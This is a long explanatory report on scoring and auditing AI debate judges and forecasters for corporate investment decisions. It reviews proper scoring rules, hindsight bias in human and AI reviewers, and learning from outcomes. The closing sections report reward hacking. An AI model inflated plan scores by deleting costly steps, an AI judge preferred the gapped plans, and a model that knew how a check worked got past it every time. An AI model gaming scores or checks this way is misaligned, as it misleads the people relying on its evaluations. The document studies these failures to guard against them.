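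The theorem concerns what a perfectly calculating expert could gain, but actual forecasters may not find the opportunity. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), three simulated agents learned to trade in a decision market. The organiser chose about as well when it always took the top option as when it used a lottery, although the first agent to trade earned much more than the others when the organiser always took the top option. However, these agents were forecasting a simple game with urns, and a language model that writes a persuasive verdict has more ways to influence a board.

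A single judge can work without a lottery, because the company can reward it for recommending the better plan. Chen and colleagues prove that this is possible when the company simply wants the highest expected value, generalising a special case from Othman and Sandholm. One such rule gives the judge a point if the chosen plan succeeds and subtracts the Brier score:

score = y − (p − y)²,

where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and higher is better. A judge who believes the chosen plan has probability q, and reports it honestly, expects q − q(1 − q) = q². That is 0.36 for plan A and 0.0025 for plan B, so steering towards the hopeless plan no longer pays. The rule still gives no reason for accuracy about the rejected plan, beyond ranking it lower.

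This assumes that the judge cares only about its score. Debaters also gain when the judge picks their plan, because they win the debate. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), Boutilier designed rules that compensate experts when the decision goes against their wishes, so that they have no reason to mislead. With AI debaters, the developer sets the reward for winning, so it knows roughly how much compensation is needed. But Boutilier's model assumes that the decision does not affect the event being forecast, so the method suits a forecast of industry orders better than a forecast of the plant's profits, which depend on the decision.

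*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* also relies on questions that can be answered whichever option is chosen. Its mechanisms score experts on observable proxies for each option's consequences, so the organiser can always choose the option that looks best. For the manufacturer, a proxy for the licence's results could be the royalties a competitor earns in 2029 from a similar licence. The company can score that forecast even if it builds its own plant instead, but it has to judge how closely the competitor resembles it.

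Alternatively, the company could score forecasts from a panel that has no say in the decision. The panel would have no reason to skew its forecasts to influence the decision, but its scores would be evidence of the panel's skill, not the judge's.

### What the questions leave out

A strategist could object that a judge might do well on every question in the list and still choose plans badly. On this view, a sound strategy has to serve the right aims, withstand rare disasters and be coherent, and none of these is easy to turn into a question that resolves by a set date. Good Judgment makes a related complaint that many ForecastBench questions have answers in sports or climate databases, while decision-makers ask about new risks and situations with little data.

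The objection is weakest on how the parts of a plan interact. In the table, the judge gives an 81% chance that the plant opens on time and a 65% chance that industry orders grow. The chance of both could be anywhere from 46% to 65%, so a judge who is right about each event could still be wrong by up to 19 points about the combination. The company can ask about the combination separately. The profit target also depends on all the parts working together, but its outcome won't be known until 2032.

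Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible combinations. An AI model can easily forecast all of them, but only one will happen, so forecasts about how events interact take a long time to test. A company would therefore have to choose the few combinations on which the verdict depends.

Forecasts of rare disasters are harder to score. Suppose a coastal plant has a 1% chance of ruin and the judge says 0.1%. The error raises the judge's expected Brier score by only (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081. By the formula from Foresight Arena, it would take about 3,000 independent plans to show that a judge who says 1% is better. The best remedy is to ask judges about warning signs that occur more often, such as minor floods, failed safety inspections or rising insurance quotations. A judge who is repeatedly surprised by minor floods probably shouldn't assess the risk of a major one. Even a good record on minor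 floods doesn't rule out misjudging the flood that destroys the plant, because it may have different causes.

The objection is right about values. The company can score the judge's forecast of how many jobs it would lose under the licence, but no outcome will settle how much profit a job is worth. If the judge chose the plant because it would keep the company's engineers together, a board with other priorities could reach the opposite verdict even if every forecast were perfect. The judge should therefore state which of its reasons are predictions and which are priorities, so that no one takes a good Brier score as support for the priorities.

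### Correct forecasts and sound reasons

A correct forecast can also come from bad reasoning. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens. It gave six AI models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4, 120 questions whose answers were already known, excluding any that a model might have seen answered in training. When the models searched for evidence, they could find only articles from before a simulated forecast date. In one condition, the models also had to draw a graph of the events that would lead to the outcome.

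A separate AI system with access to each outcome then collected articles and drew a reference graph of the events that had led to it. Chi and colleagues measured how many of a model's sources were among those articles, and how many of the five most important events in the reference graph appeared in the model's graph.

| Condition and measure | Correct forecasts | Incorrect forecasts |
|---|---|---|
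| Search only: sources in the reference collection | 63.7% | 61.5% |
| Search and graph: sources in the reference collection | 62.6% | 48.0% |
| Search and graph: key events in the model's graph | 10.8% | 8.0% |

With search alone, correct forecasts had only slightly better sources than incorrect ones. The difference was larger when models had to draw a graph, though one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sometimes had better sources for its incorrect forecasts. Drawing the graph also lowered overall accuracy from 68.8% to 64.4%. Chi and colleagues suggest that models could identify relevant events but had trouble weighing them and turning them into a probability. A debate judge has the same task, so a well-organised account of the causes does not guarantee a good forecast.

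The low figures for key events do not mean that nine tenths of the reasoning was wrong, because a match needed similar wording and a date within seven days. Some key events also happened after the forecast date, so a model could include them only by predicting them. The reference graphs contained mistakes too. Human reviewers checked 492 events from the graphs and accepted 68.3%, while 23.0% were invented, had the wrong date or did not match their source.

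Another weakness of a reference graph that starts from the outcome is that it can credit only causes that operated. Suppose one debater argued carefully that a trade ban was a serious risk to the plant, and no ban came. The graph of the plant's success would not include the ban, so the argument would earn no credit, even if the risk had been real. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* describes a similar danger for people who analyse failed forecasts on live questions. They cannot rerun the forecast with only the information available at the time, so their analysis is open to hindsight bias.

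Wang and colleagues could trace errors in more detail because they had logged everything their agents read. Some agents trusted a specific rumour about a launch date over a newer official statement. Others applied facts from one case to another, such as a different coin's production schedule. A reviewer could catch both mistakes on the day of the forecast. Agents also followed box-office forecasts that all overestimated a film's opening, but this is harder to call a mistake because they may have had good reason to trust those forecasts at the time.

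## Auditing the decision afterwards

Reviewers can look for mistakes like these in the debate over the plant before any forecast can be checked. In a decision audit, they grade how the judge reached the verdict, using only what was on record at the time. They can examine the case for the rejected licence as closely as the case for the plant. But the grade is an opinion, and reviewers who know how a plan turned out tend to grade the decision differently from those who don't.

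### What auditors look for

An audit covers the options, the evidence, the probabilities and the reasons that would have changed the choice. For the plant and the licence, the auditors might use a list like this.

| Part of the decision | Question | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Did the debate cover every serious option, including doing neither? | Nobody mentioned a smaller plant. |
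| Evidence | Did the judge check the claims that mattered most? | The judge relied on a demand study without noticing that the builder had paid for it. |
| Probabilities | Do they follow from the evidence and fit together? | The judge gave the plant a 60% chance of reaching its target but a 50% chance of opening in time to do so. |
| Reasons that would have changed the choice | What finding would have reversed the verdict, and did anyone look for it? | The verdict depended on a forecast of orders that neither debater questioned. |

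Auditors can often work out the last part with arithmetic. The judge gave the plant a 60% chance of reaching the profit target and the licence 45%, and put the chance of the plant opening on time at 81%. If a late plant cannot reach the target, the judge must have believed that a plant that opened on time had a 0.60/0.81, or 74%, chance of reaching it. The licence would overtake the plant if that figure fell below 0.45/0.81, or about 56%, or if the chance of getting the building permit fell from 95% to below about 71%. If the debaters spent most of their time on the permit and hardly mentioned demand, the auditors should mark the debate down.

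If the judge is an AI model and the company has kept that version, auditors can also test whether the judge's stated reasons affected its verdict. They could halve the growth shown in the order book, leave the rest of the file unchanged and run the judge several more times. If it still gives the plant a 60% chance, the order book had little effect on the verdict, even if the judge's explanation listed it first. This test wouldn't work on a board of directors, because they would remember the original figures.

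### Reviews in armies, hospitals and boardrooms

Organisations have reviewed their decisions for decades. In the US Army's after-action review, the members of a unit discuss what they planned to do, what happened, why the two differed and what to change. Because the people involved speak for themselves, the review can bring out facts that nobody wrote down. However, it starts from a result that everyone in the room already knows.

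Hospitals hold morbidity and mortality conferences, where doctors discuss deaths and complications and ask whether better care would have prevented them. Choosing cases this way misses bad decisions that happen to turn out well. If a doctor prescribes a dangerous combination of drugs and the patient recovers, the conference may never discuss the case. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, similarly remark that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. The manufacturer should therefore audit all its large decisions or a random sample of them.

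*Before You Make That Big Decision* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2011) lists 12 questions for executives to ask about a strategic recommendation, such as whether the team considered credible alternatives, whether anyone disagreed, where the numbers came from and whether the worst case is bad enough. The checklist is for use before a decision, so none of the answers depends on the result. Auditors can answer the same questions years later from a complete file.

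Kahneman and colleagues cite a McKinsey study of more than 1,000 business investments, in which companies that worked to reduce bias in their decisions earned returns up to seven percentage points higher. The study relied on managers' own accounts of past decisions. Managers who know an investment succeeded may remember a more careful process than they followed. That bias in memory would produce the same pattern even if the process had made no difference.

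### How a known result changes the grade

Psychologists have measured this kind of distortion since the 1970s. In an early demonstration of hindsight bias, Fischhoff (1975) gave people descriptions of situations and asked how likely various outcomes were. As Baron and Hershey recount, he told some of them which outcome had occurred and asked what probability people who did not know would give it. Their answers were higher than the probabilities uninformed people actually gave.

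Baron and Hershey tested whether results also affect grades when reviewers already know the probabilities. They gave 20 students a list of medical decisions, including one about a 55-year-old man with heart disease. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). On average, they gave a decision 0.70 points more when it succeeded than when it failed.

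Two larger studies have since repeated the heart case. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, showed each of 692 people online one version. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, included the case in a long survey of 2,058 Americans. The table gives ratings of the operation when a doctor made the decision, but the 2023 figures also include versions in which the patient decided.

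| Study | Risk of death in the success version | Risk of death in the failure version | Mean rating after success | Mean rating after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | 8% | 8% | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | 8% | 8% | 1.78 | 0.68 |
| Toubia and colleagues | 8% | 2% | 1.66 | 0.88 |

In the survey by Toubia and colleagues, the two versions differed in risk as well as result. The patient died in the version with the safer operation, so people who ignored the result should have rated that decision higher. Respondents rated it 0.78 points lower, so the gap probably understates the effect of the result. The same people gave average ratings of 1.64 and 1.04 when they answered again about a month later.

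Reviewers can show outcome bias even if they believe outcomes are irrelevant. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether they should have taken outcomes into account, and the seven who said no still showed the bias. In the 2023 study, most participants thought the outcome should count, but the 44 who thought it should not still rated the decision higher after success (1.71 on average) than after failure (0.96).

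Professionals also let outcomes influence how they judge decisions. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) had 112 practising anaesthetists review 21 cases in which patients had come to harm. They wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the harm was temporary or permanent. The proportion of "appropriate" ratings for care fell by 31 percentage points when temporary harm was changed to permanent, and rose by 28 points when permanent harm was changed to temporary.

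News about the rejected option also affects the grade. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 40 people rated choices between gambles, such as $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated a choice about 10 points higher when the chosen gamble won than when it lost, and 5 points higher when the rejected gamble would have lost than when it would have won. An auditor who hears that a competitor's licence has failed will probably rate the decision to build the plant more highly, even if nobody could have predicted that failure.

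These biases can lead people to trust the worse decision-maker. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would let a classmate choose between two decks of cards for both of them, with each winning $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was half red and half black, and nobody knew the proportions in the other. In one condition, the classmate drew from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red deck. Switching was sensible after a black card but a mistake after a red one, because a red card suggested that the unknown deck had more red cards than black.

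The classmate who drew red won again on the second draw, and the one who drew black lost again. Of the 14 students who changed their minds about the winner, 13 became more willing to let the winner decide. Of the 15 who changed their minds about the loser, 12 became less willing to let the loser decide, although the loser had made the better choice.

Knowing the result may influence reviewers partly by drawing their attention to the arguments that fit it. In one experiment, students gave more weight to the reasons for a doctor's decision, relative to the reasons against it, when they learned that it had turned out well than when they learned that it had turned out badly. Baron and Hershey did not find this for patients' decisions or for medical tests, so the shift in attention can explain only part of the result's influence. If the plant fails, auditors who know about the failure may still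 find the losing debater's warnings more convincing than they were in 2027.

### Tests on AI reviewers

A company could ask an AI model to audit hundreds of files, but models can show the same biases. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated an experiment on legal judgments with four models. Each model estimated the chance that someone's risky behaviour would cause harm. After being told whether harm had followed, it estimated the chance again and rated the person's recklessness, negligence, blame and deserved punishment.

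People in the original experiment changed their ratings after learning the result, even though they had already written down an estimate. The largest gap between their ratings after harm and after no harm was 0.83 standard deviations. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, the gaps ranged from 1.43 to 5.97 standard deviations. The models' answers varied only about half as much as people's, which nearly doubles a gap measured in standard deviations. This explains part of the difference but cannot account for the largest gaps. Gemini Pro gave too few usable answers for a reliable comparison.

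In another experiment, Almeida and colleagues showed the models both results side by side. GPT-4 put the chance of harm at 50% in both cases every time, and its ratings of negligence no longer differed significantly, but it still assigned more blame and punishment when harm had followed. Claude 2.1's gaps in blame and punishment grew, and so did most of Llama 2's gaps. Showing reviewers both possible results is therefore not a reliable remedy, at least for models from 2023.

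A newer model showed no significant effect of the result in the heart case. Toubia and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini answer as if it were each of their participants, and it approved of the operation whether or not the patient survived. But the model was imitating particular people rather than auditing a decision, and all its ratings were near the top of the scale, where a difference is hard to see. The operation was also safer in the failure version, so an unbiased reviewer might have rated that decision higher, and equal ratings could hide a small outcome bias.

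AI reviewers may also excuse bad reasoning that leads to a correct answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this bias as "fallacy oversight". Its example is an argument that correctly concludes that 3.8 is greater than 3.11, but for the wrong reason that 3.8 has fewer digits. A reviewer who knew that the plant had made money might similarly overlook a bad argument for building it.

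Telling auditors to ignore the result may not stop it from influencing their grades. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied AI reviewers that had seen an earlier score for the same work. In tests on one model and task, neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the earlier score's influence. Auditors should therefore not see one another's grades before giving their own.

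The company cannot detect the bias by reading a model's explanations either. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), AI reviewers favoured answers labelled as recent or as coming from an expert, but seldom mentioned the labels in their reasons. The company has to change the reported result and see whether the grade changes. It should do this with the model it intends to use, because biases differ between models. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of them.

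### Hiding the result from the auditors

The best protection is to hide the result from the auditors. The company gives them only the record from the time of the decision, and each auditor grades it alone before they discuss it. The company also removes the names of the people and models involved, since a label such as "expert" can influence the grade.

To measure the bias, the company gives the same file to a second group and adds a short report of how the plan turned out. It decides at random whether each reviewer reads about a success or a failure. The following average grades, on the scale from −3 to 3, are invented for illustration.

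| What reviewers read | Average grade |
|---|---|
| The decision-time record only | 1.2 |
| The record and a report of success | 1.6 |
| The record and a report of failure | 0.5 |

The company uses the grade of 1.2. The 1.1-point gap between the other two grades measures how much knowing the result influences reviewers of this kind. Compared with the 1.2 grade, learning of a success adds 0.4 points and learning of a failure subtracts 0.7. Aiyer and colleagues could not separate these two effects because neither their study nor the original included people who were told no outcome.

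The number of reviewers needed depends on how much their grades vary. In the 2023 replication, the standard deviation was 0.81 after success and 1.47 after failure. With the usual one-sided 5% test and 80% power, each version needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.81² + 1.47²) / gap²

reviewers. A gap of 1.1 points takes 15 reviewers per version, and a gap half as large takes 58. Few companies could find that many human auditors for one file, but they can combine results from several files. An AI reviewer can read both versions of every old file in separate sessions, which makes the test cheap to repeat whenever the company changes models.

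The invented reports have to be believable, and the company should tell human reviewers afterwards that they were invented and keep the resulting grades out of anyone's appraisal. Keeping the real result secret is harder. By 2032 everyone at the manufacturer will know how the plant did, so the auditors would have to be outsiders who have not followed the industry. An AI reviewer may have learned the result in training, as in a backtest. The simplest solution is to do the audit in the weeks after the decision, before there is a result to hide.

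### When auditors disagree

Auditors who don't know the result can still disagree with one another. In *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors*, Hayward and Hofer (2001) had 14 doctors review the records of 111 patients who had died in hospital and rate whether better care could have prevented each death. The reliability of two reviewers' combined ratings was 0.34, on a scale where 0 means that ratings reflect only the reviewers' errors and 1 means that they reflect only real differences between cases. If one reviewer has reliability r, the average of k reviewers has reliability

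kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

A figure of 0.34 for two reviewers implies about 0.20 for one and about 0.72 for the average of ten. This calculation assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently, but AI reviewers often do not.

Auditors may agree more often when asked for specific faults than when asked for an overall grade. Two auditors may argue indefinitely over whether the judge's reasoning deserved a 1 or a 2, but they can check the file to see whether the judge used an out-of-date order figure. They will still disagree in some cases because they have different priorities, such as how much risk the company should take, and the board then has to say which priorities apply.

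Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, faced this problem in a study of insurance claims. There was no list of correct decisions, and compiling one would have meant asking experts whose answers might differ. Helzner instead measures how consistently a decision-maker chooses the option with the higher expected utility, which is the value of each possible result to the decision-maker, weighted by its probability. With two options, the chance of choosing A is

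1 / (1 + e^(−α(U_A − U_B))),

where U_A and U_B are the expected utilities and α measures consistency. At α = 0 the decision-maker chooses at random, and as α grows the choice becomes almost certain to go to the better option.

Suppose the manufacturer's judge scores plans only on reaching the profit target, giving the plant 0.60 and the licence 0.45. It would choose the plant 82% of the time with α = 10 and 95% of the time with α = 20. If repeated runs on the same file often produced different verdicts, the company would know the judge was unreliable without asking anyone which plan was better.

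Helzner tested the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using insurance claims and gambles with urns, to see whether a setting that makes a model's output more random also changed α. Helzner found an effect in two of the four combinations of model and task. The method estimated α well, but at realistic sample sizes it provided little information about the decision-maker's beliefs and values. A judge who always overestimates demand can also be perfectly consistent, so auditors still need to compare the judge's beliefs with the evidence.

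### The risk of rewarding paperwork

People who expect an audit have a reason to write for the auditors. A debater can mention three alternatives that nobody would choose, or a judge can cite every document without using any of them, and reviewers may still be impressed. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, earlier research found that fake references and elaborate formatting influence both human and AI reviewers, and that AI reviewers prefer longer answers. The AI graders in ValueBlindBench, which gave low marks to short correct explanations, would also encourage padding. Good grades may also be only weakly related to good results, as seemed to be the case with GPT-5's grades for the trading agents' reasoning.

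Auditors can discourage padding by limiting the file's length and checking a random sample of its claims against the original documents. Evidence from mathematics supports examining the steps of a decision. *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites research in which feedback on each step of a solution trained better checkers than feedback on the final answer alone. This may not apply as well to business plans, because their steps can include guesses about competitors, which are harder to mark right or wrong than steps in a proof.

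Rerunning the judge with altered evidence is harder to fool with good writing, because it tests how the judge uses the evidence. Over many decisions, the company can also compare audit grades with outcomes. If plans with good grades succeed no more often than plans of similar difficulty with poor grades, the auditors are probably grading how well the decisions were documented rather than how well they were made.

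### When a bad result is fair evidence

In real reviews, the decision-maker often knows something that the reviewer does not, and the result can be a clue to what it was. Baron and Hershey gave the participants in their experiments all the relevant information that the decision-maker had, but they do not argue that reviewers should always ignore results.

Suppose managers prepared the evidence for 100 plans, and all the files look equally good. In 20 of the files, the managers left out a warning they had received, and 16 of those plans fail. Of the other 80 plans, 32 fail. So a third of the 48 failures involve a hidden warning, compared with about 8% of the 52 successes. A reviewer who knows that a plan failed has good reason to suspect that something is missing from its file. The anaesthetists in the 1991 study may have reasoned similarly, taking permanent harm as a sign of poor care that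 the notes did not mention.

Baron and Hershey add that results are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their reviewers. People can also use results to estimate the odds that similar decisions will succeed. If three plants in a row fail, the company should lower its estimate of the next one's chances, even if it had good reasons to build all three. Helzner is more sceptical of using results to grade decisions directly, because that requires strong assumptions, such as that the decision-maker had suitable incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

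American courts mostly disregard results when they review company directors' decisions. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted in good faith, on an informed basis and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Shareholders who sue over a failed plan have to overcome that presumption, for example by showing that the directors had a conflict of interest or were grossly negligent in gathering information. If they fail, the court generally does not consider whether the plan was wise.

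In *Joy v. North* (1982), a federal appeals court justified the business judgment rule partly by the danger of hindsight. It reasoned that courts cannot easily reconstruct the circumstances of a business decision years later, when a reasoned choice may look like a wild guess. It added that profitable plans often involve risk, and that shareholders can protect themselves by owning shares in many companies. If directors had to pay for every failure, they would avoid risks that shareholders want them to take.

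Doctors and drivers have no such protection. In a negligence case, the court must decide how foreseeable the harm was when it already knows that the harm occurred. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 article by Oeberst and Goeckenjan, who found evidence of hindsight bias in court judges' assessments of negligence. Harsher penalties after worse results may still be justified. Baron and Hershey note that it is usually difficult to establish what someone knew, and that the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent the person was.

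The business judgment rule does not excuse a careless process, even if the plan looks profitable. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found Trans Union's directors grossly negligent for approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, even though the price of $55 a share was far above the market price of about $38. The directors had relied on a 20-minute talk and had not read the merger agreement. After the ruling, boards commonly paid investment banks for written opinions that a price was fair. These opinions help protect directors in court whether or not they improve the decision.

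Unlike a court, the manufacturer wants to know whether to rely on its judge again, not who should pay for a loss, so it need not presume that the judge acted well. It also has a more complete record than a court usually gets, because an AI judge reads only the documents and the transcript, and the decision-time record contains both. The record doesn't show what the model learned in training, but auditors can question the same version of the model about that. If a plant fails, the manufacturer therefore has good reason to ask the managers and the debaters what they left out, but the failure is a poor reason to lower the grade that blinded auditors gave the judge.

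## Giving the scores back to judges and debaters

After a company scores a human judge, the judge can read the scores and adjust. An AI judge can read lessons from earlier cases before the next debate, or its developer can train it by changing the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In each case, the judge learns to do whatever raised the score, which may not be the same as choosing sound plans.

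### One year of 40 debates

Suppose a group of factories debates 40 pairs of plans in 2027 and carries out the plan that wins each debate. Every plan has a profit target for 2031. As with the second plant, four of the judge's forecasts in each debate come due by mid-2029. Three auditors grade each verdict within weeks. The staff time in the table is invented.

| | Outcome scores | Forecast scores | Audit grades |
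|---|---|---|---|
| Signals from the year's debates | 40 results | 160 early results | 120 grades of 40 verdicts |
| Equivalent independent signals | About 14 | About 46 | At most 40 |
| When they arrive | 2032 | Late 2027 to mid-2029 | Within weeks |
| Evidence about rejected plans | None | Almost none | As much as for chosen plans |
| What raises the score | Choosing plans that succeed, on merit or by luck | Accurate probabilities for events that someone can check | Reasoning that auditors approve of |
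| Staff time | 20 days | 15 days | 120 days |

The second row uses the formula for effective sample size, with a correlation of 0.05 between the results of different plans. For forecasts, it assumes a correlation of 0.3 within a plan but only 0.01 between plans, because permits and opening dates depend less on the economy than profits do. Counting the audit grades overstates how informative they are. If the auditors agreed no better than the doctors who reviewed hospital deaths, the average of three grades would have a reliability of only about 0.44.

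Outcome scores are easy to produce and hard to dispute, but the judge would often get a bad score for a correct choice. Suppose again that sound plans succeed 70% of the time and unsound ones 40%, and that the judge picks the sound plan in 32 of the 40 debates. About 14 of the chosen plans will fail, and about ten of those will be sound plans that were unlucky. A judge that changed its approach after every failure would be wrong to do so two times out of three.

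Outcome scores suit debaters even less. If the company assigns each debater a plan to defend, a debater with a bad plan will score badly however well it argues, and the debater whose plan loses will get no outcome score. The company can still score both debaters' forecasts, and auditors can check their claims against the documents.

### Lessons written after bad luck

Many AI agents write themselves notes after a task and read them before the next one. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether bad luck leads agents to write bad advice in these notes. It used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting a day's sales records, each with two tools that did the same job. In a log of at least 180 runs per tool, one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%.

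Nakayashiki scripted a previous run that used one of the tools, and assigned it either a success or a temporary failure regardless of which tool it used. An AI model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the previous result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

Even after one more failure, the better tool had a clearly better record in the log. The 11 models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when they read the lesson written after that failure, and 0.4% of the time when they read an irrelevant note instead. The lesson had this effect only alongside news of the failure. When models read the same lesson after a success, they chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time.

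The instructions for writing lessons came from ReasoningBank, a published memory system for agents, which has separate instructions for successes and failures. The failure instructions tell the model to explain why the run failed and how to prevent this in future, as if the decision must have been at fault. Nakayashiki tried two changes. Telling the model to judge the decision by the information available beforehand cut the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instructions after successes and failures, and letting the model reply that nothing needed to change, cut it to 3.1%.

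Six models accounted for most of the effect. The table shows how often they chose the worse tool after the better one had failed.

| Model | Original instructions | Told to judge the decision | Same instructions for both results | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
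| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

Under the original instructions, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in these tests, while the effect was about five percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and about three for GPT-6 Luna. Each model read only its own lessons, so the differences could come from how the models write lessons or how they read them. Neither change helped Mistral Large 4 much, so a company would have to test any remedy on the model it uses.

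Some of the switching was reasonable, because in half of the tasks the log had no information on whether failures were independent, and a model could take a recent failure as a sign that the tool was currently broken. The effect was about 18 points in those tasks and about four points in tasks where the model read in the log that failures were one-off events. A lucky success of the worse tool made almost no difference, perhaps because the log contained such strong evidence against that tool. A judge of business plans has no log of hundreds of similar decisions, and Nakayashiki did not test what happens without one.

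The changed instructions may also stop a model from learning when a failure does matter. The study cannot show whether they do, because none of its failures meant that a tool had become worse.

Models already miss some real lessons when consequences arrive late. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, had models buy stock for a simulated food wholesaler over 90 days. In some versions, restaurants that received incomplete deliveries ordered less in later weeks. Nine models completed 323 runs of these versions. They wrote down the link between their own shortfalls and the lost orders in 21.4% of the runs. They also started protecting all their restaurant and catering customers from shortfalls within three days in only 3.7% of the runs.

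One run of Gemini 4 Argon found the link by comparing customers. It had protected two of the six from the start, and their orders held up while the other four customers' orders halved. It then protected all six.

Bansal and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, by having it continue from saved points in other models' runs. On a business it had not seen before, the trained model reversed its customer protection 1.0 times per quarter instead of 5.8, and the share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Average profit rose by $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133, so the gain could be due to chance. The method also depends on a simulator that can restart from any morning, which the manufacturer cannot do with the real events of 2027.

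### Holding forecasters to results or to process

Psychologists have studied a similar choice between holding people accountable for their results (outcome accountability) and for how they reached a decision (process accountability). Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed when accountability of any kind reduces bias, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, write that experiments have emphasised the benefits of process accountability but have blind spots. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, pointed out that most of the experiments lasted a single session and used tasks in which luck played little part.

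Chang and colleagues ran a longer test during the fourth year of the IARPA forecasting tournament. Over ten months, 1,850 people could answer up to 137 questions about world events. All received the same forecasting training. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to be held accountable for accuracy, for process, or for both equally. Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of the person's written reasons.

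| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Share of readings after which the reader changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

These Brier scores add up the errors on every possible answer, so for yes-or-no questions they are twice as large as on the scale used in earlier sections. The accuracy group's lead over the process group grew during the tournament. The differences between individual forecasters were smaller than those between group averages, and individuals held accountable for both accuracy and process did about as well as those held accountable for accuracy alone.

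The process group wrote the most persuasive comments, but readers who changed a forecast after reading one gained no more accuracy than readers of the other groups' comments. A judge trained on audit grades might likewise learn to write convincing verdicts without choosing better plans.

For debates over plans, this compares forecast scores with audit grades, because nobody in the tournament earned points for a plan that succeeded. The groups also received feedback on different schedules, with accuracy scores arriving about three times a month and process scores monthly. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that more detailed process feedback might have helped.

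The tournament was good for learning from results because it gave people many questions with clear answers within months. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by Tetlock, found that accountability generally did not improve judgments on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made them worse. Judging whether a plan will meet a profit target five years away may be more like those tasks than like the tournament's questions.

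### Training on a flawed score

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score has a weakness, the model will often find it given enough attempts.

RouteCast, which values a plan step by step, has a weakness of this kind. It put the second plant's expected value at about $15.7 million. If a debater leaves out the building step but still claims the $80 million for a full plant, the value rises to −1 + 0.95 × (−4 + 0.75 × 80), or $52.2 million.

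Manchuliantsau (2026), in *Win by Silence*, derives the general rule. Deleting step k changes the score by

change = p₁ × … × pₖ₋₁ × [cₖ + (1 − pₖ)R],

where R is the value of the plan from the next step onwards. For the plant, this is 0.95 × (30 + 0.15 × 56), or about $36.5 million. Of that, $28.5 million is the cost of building and $8 million is the risk that building fails.

Manchuliantsau then asked an AI model to raise the scores of 26 start-up plans. Manchuliantsau allowed the model to remove steps but did not tell it that doing so could raise the scores. The model found a higher-scoring version with a gap in it for 21 plans, and an improvement without a gap for only one. An AI judge then compared each original plan with a version that had a step cut out. In all 26 cases, it recognised the original as more complete but preferred the cut version.

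The model in this experiment revised plans in response to scores without being trained on the scores, but training would reward the same omissions. Withholding the score until a plan accounted for every claimed change raised the number of plans with a complete, higher-scoring version from one to 13. The model still found higher-scoring versions with gaps for 17 plans. In a separate test, a model that knew how the check worked and could write the records the check relied on got past it in all six cases.

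In a debate, the opponent can point out that nobody has budgeted for building the plant. The judge in the experiment noticed such gaps but was not deterred by them, so the company should add the missing step back and recalculate the value before asking for a verdict.

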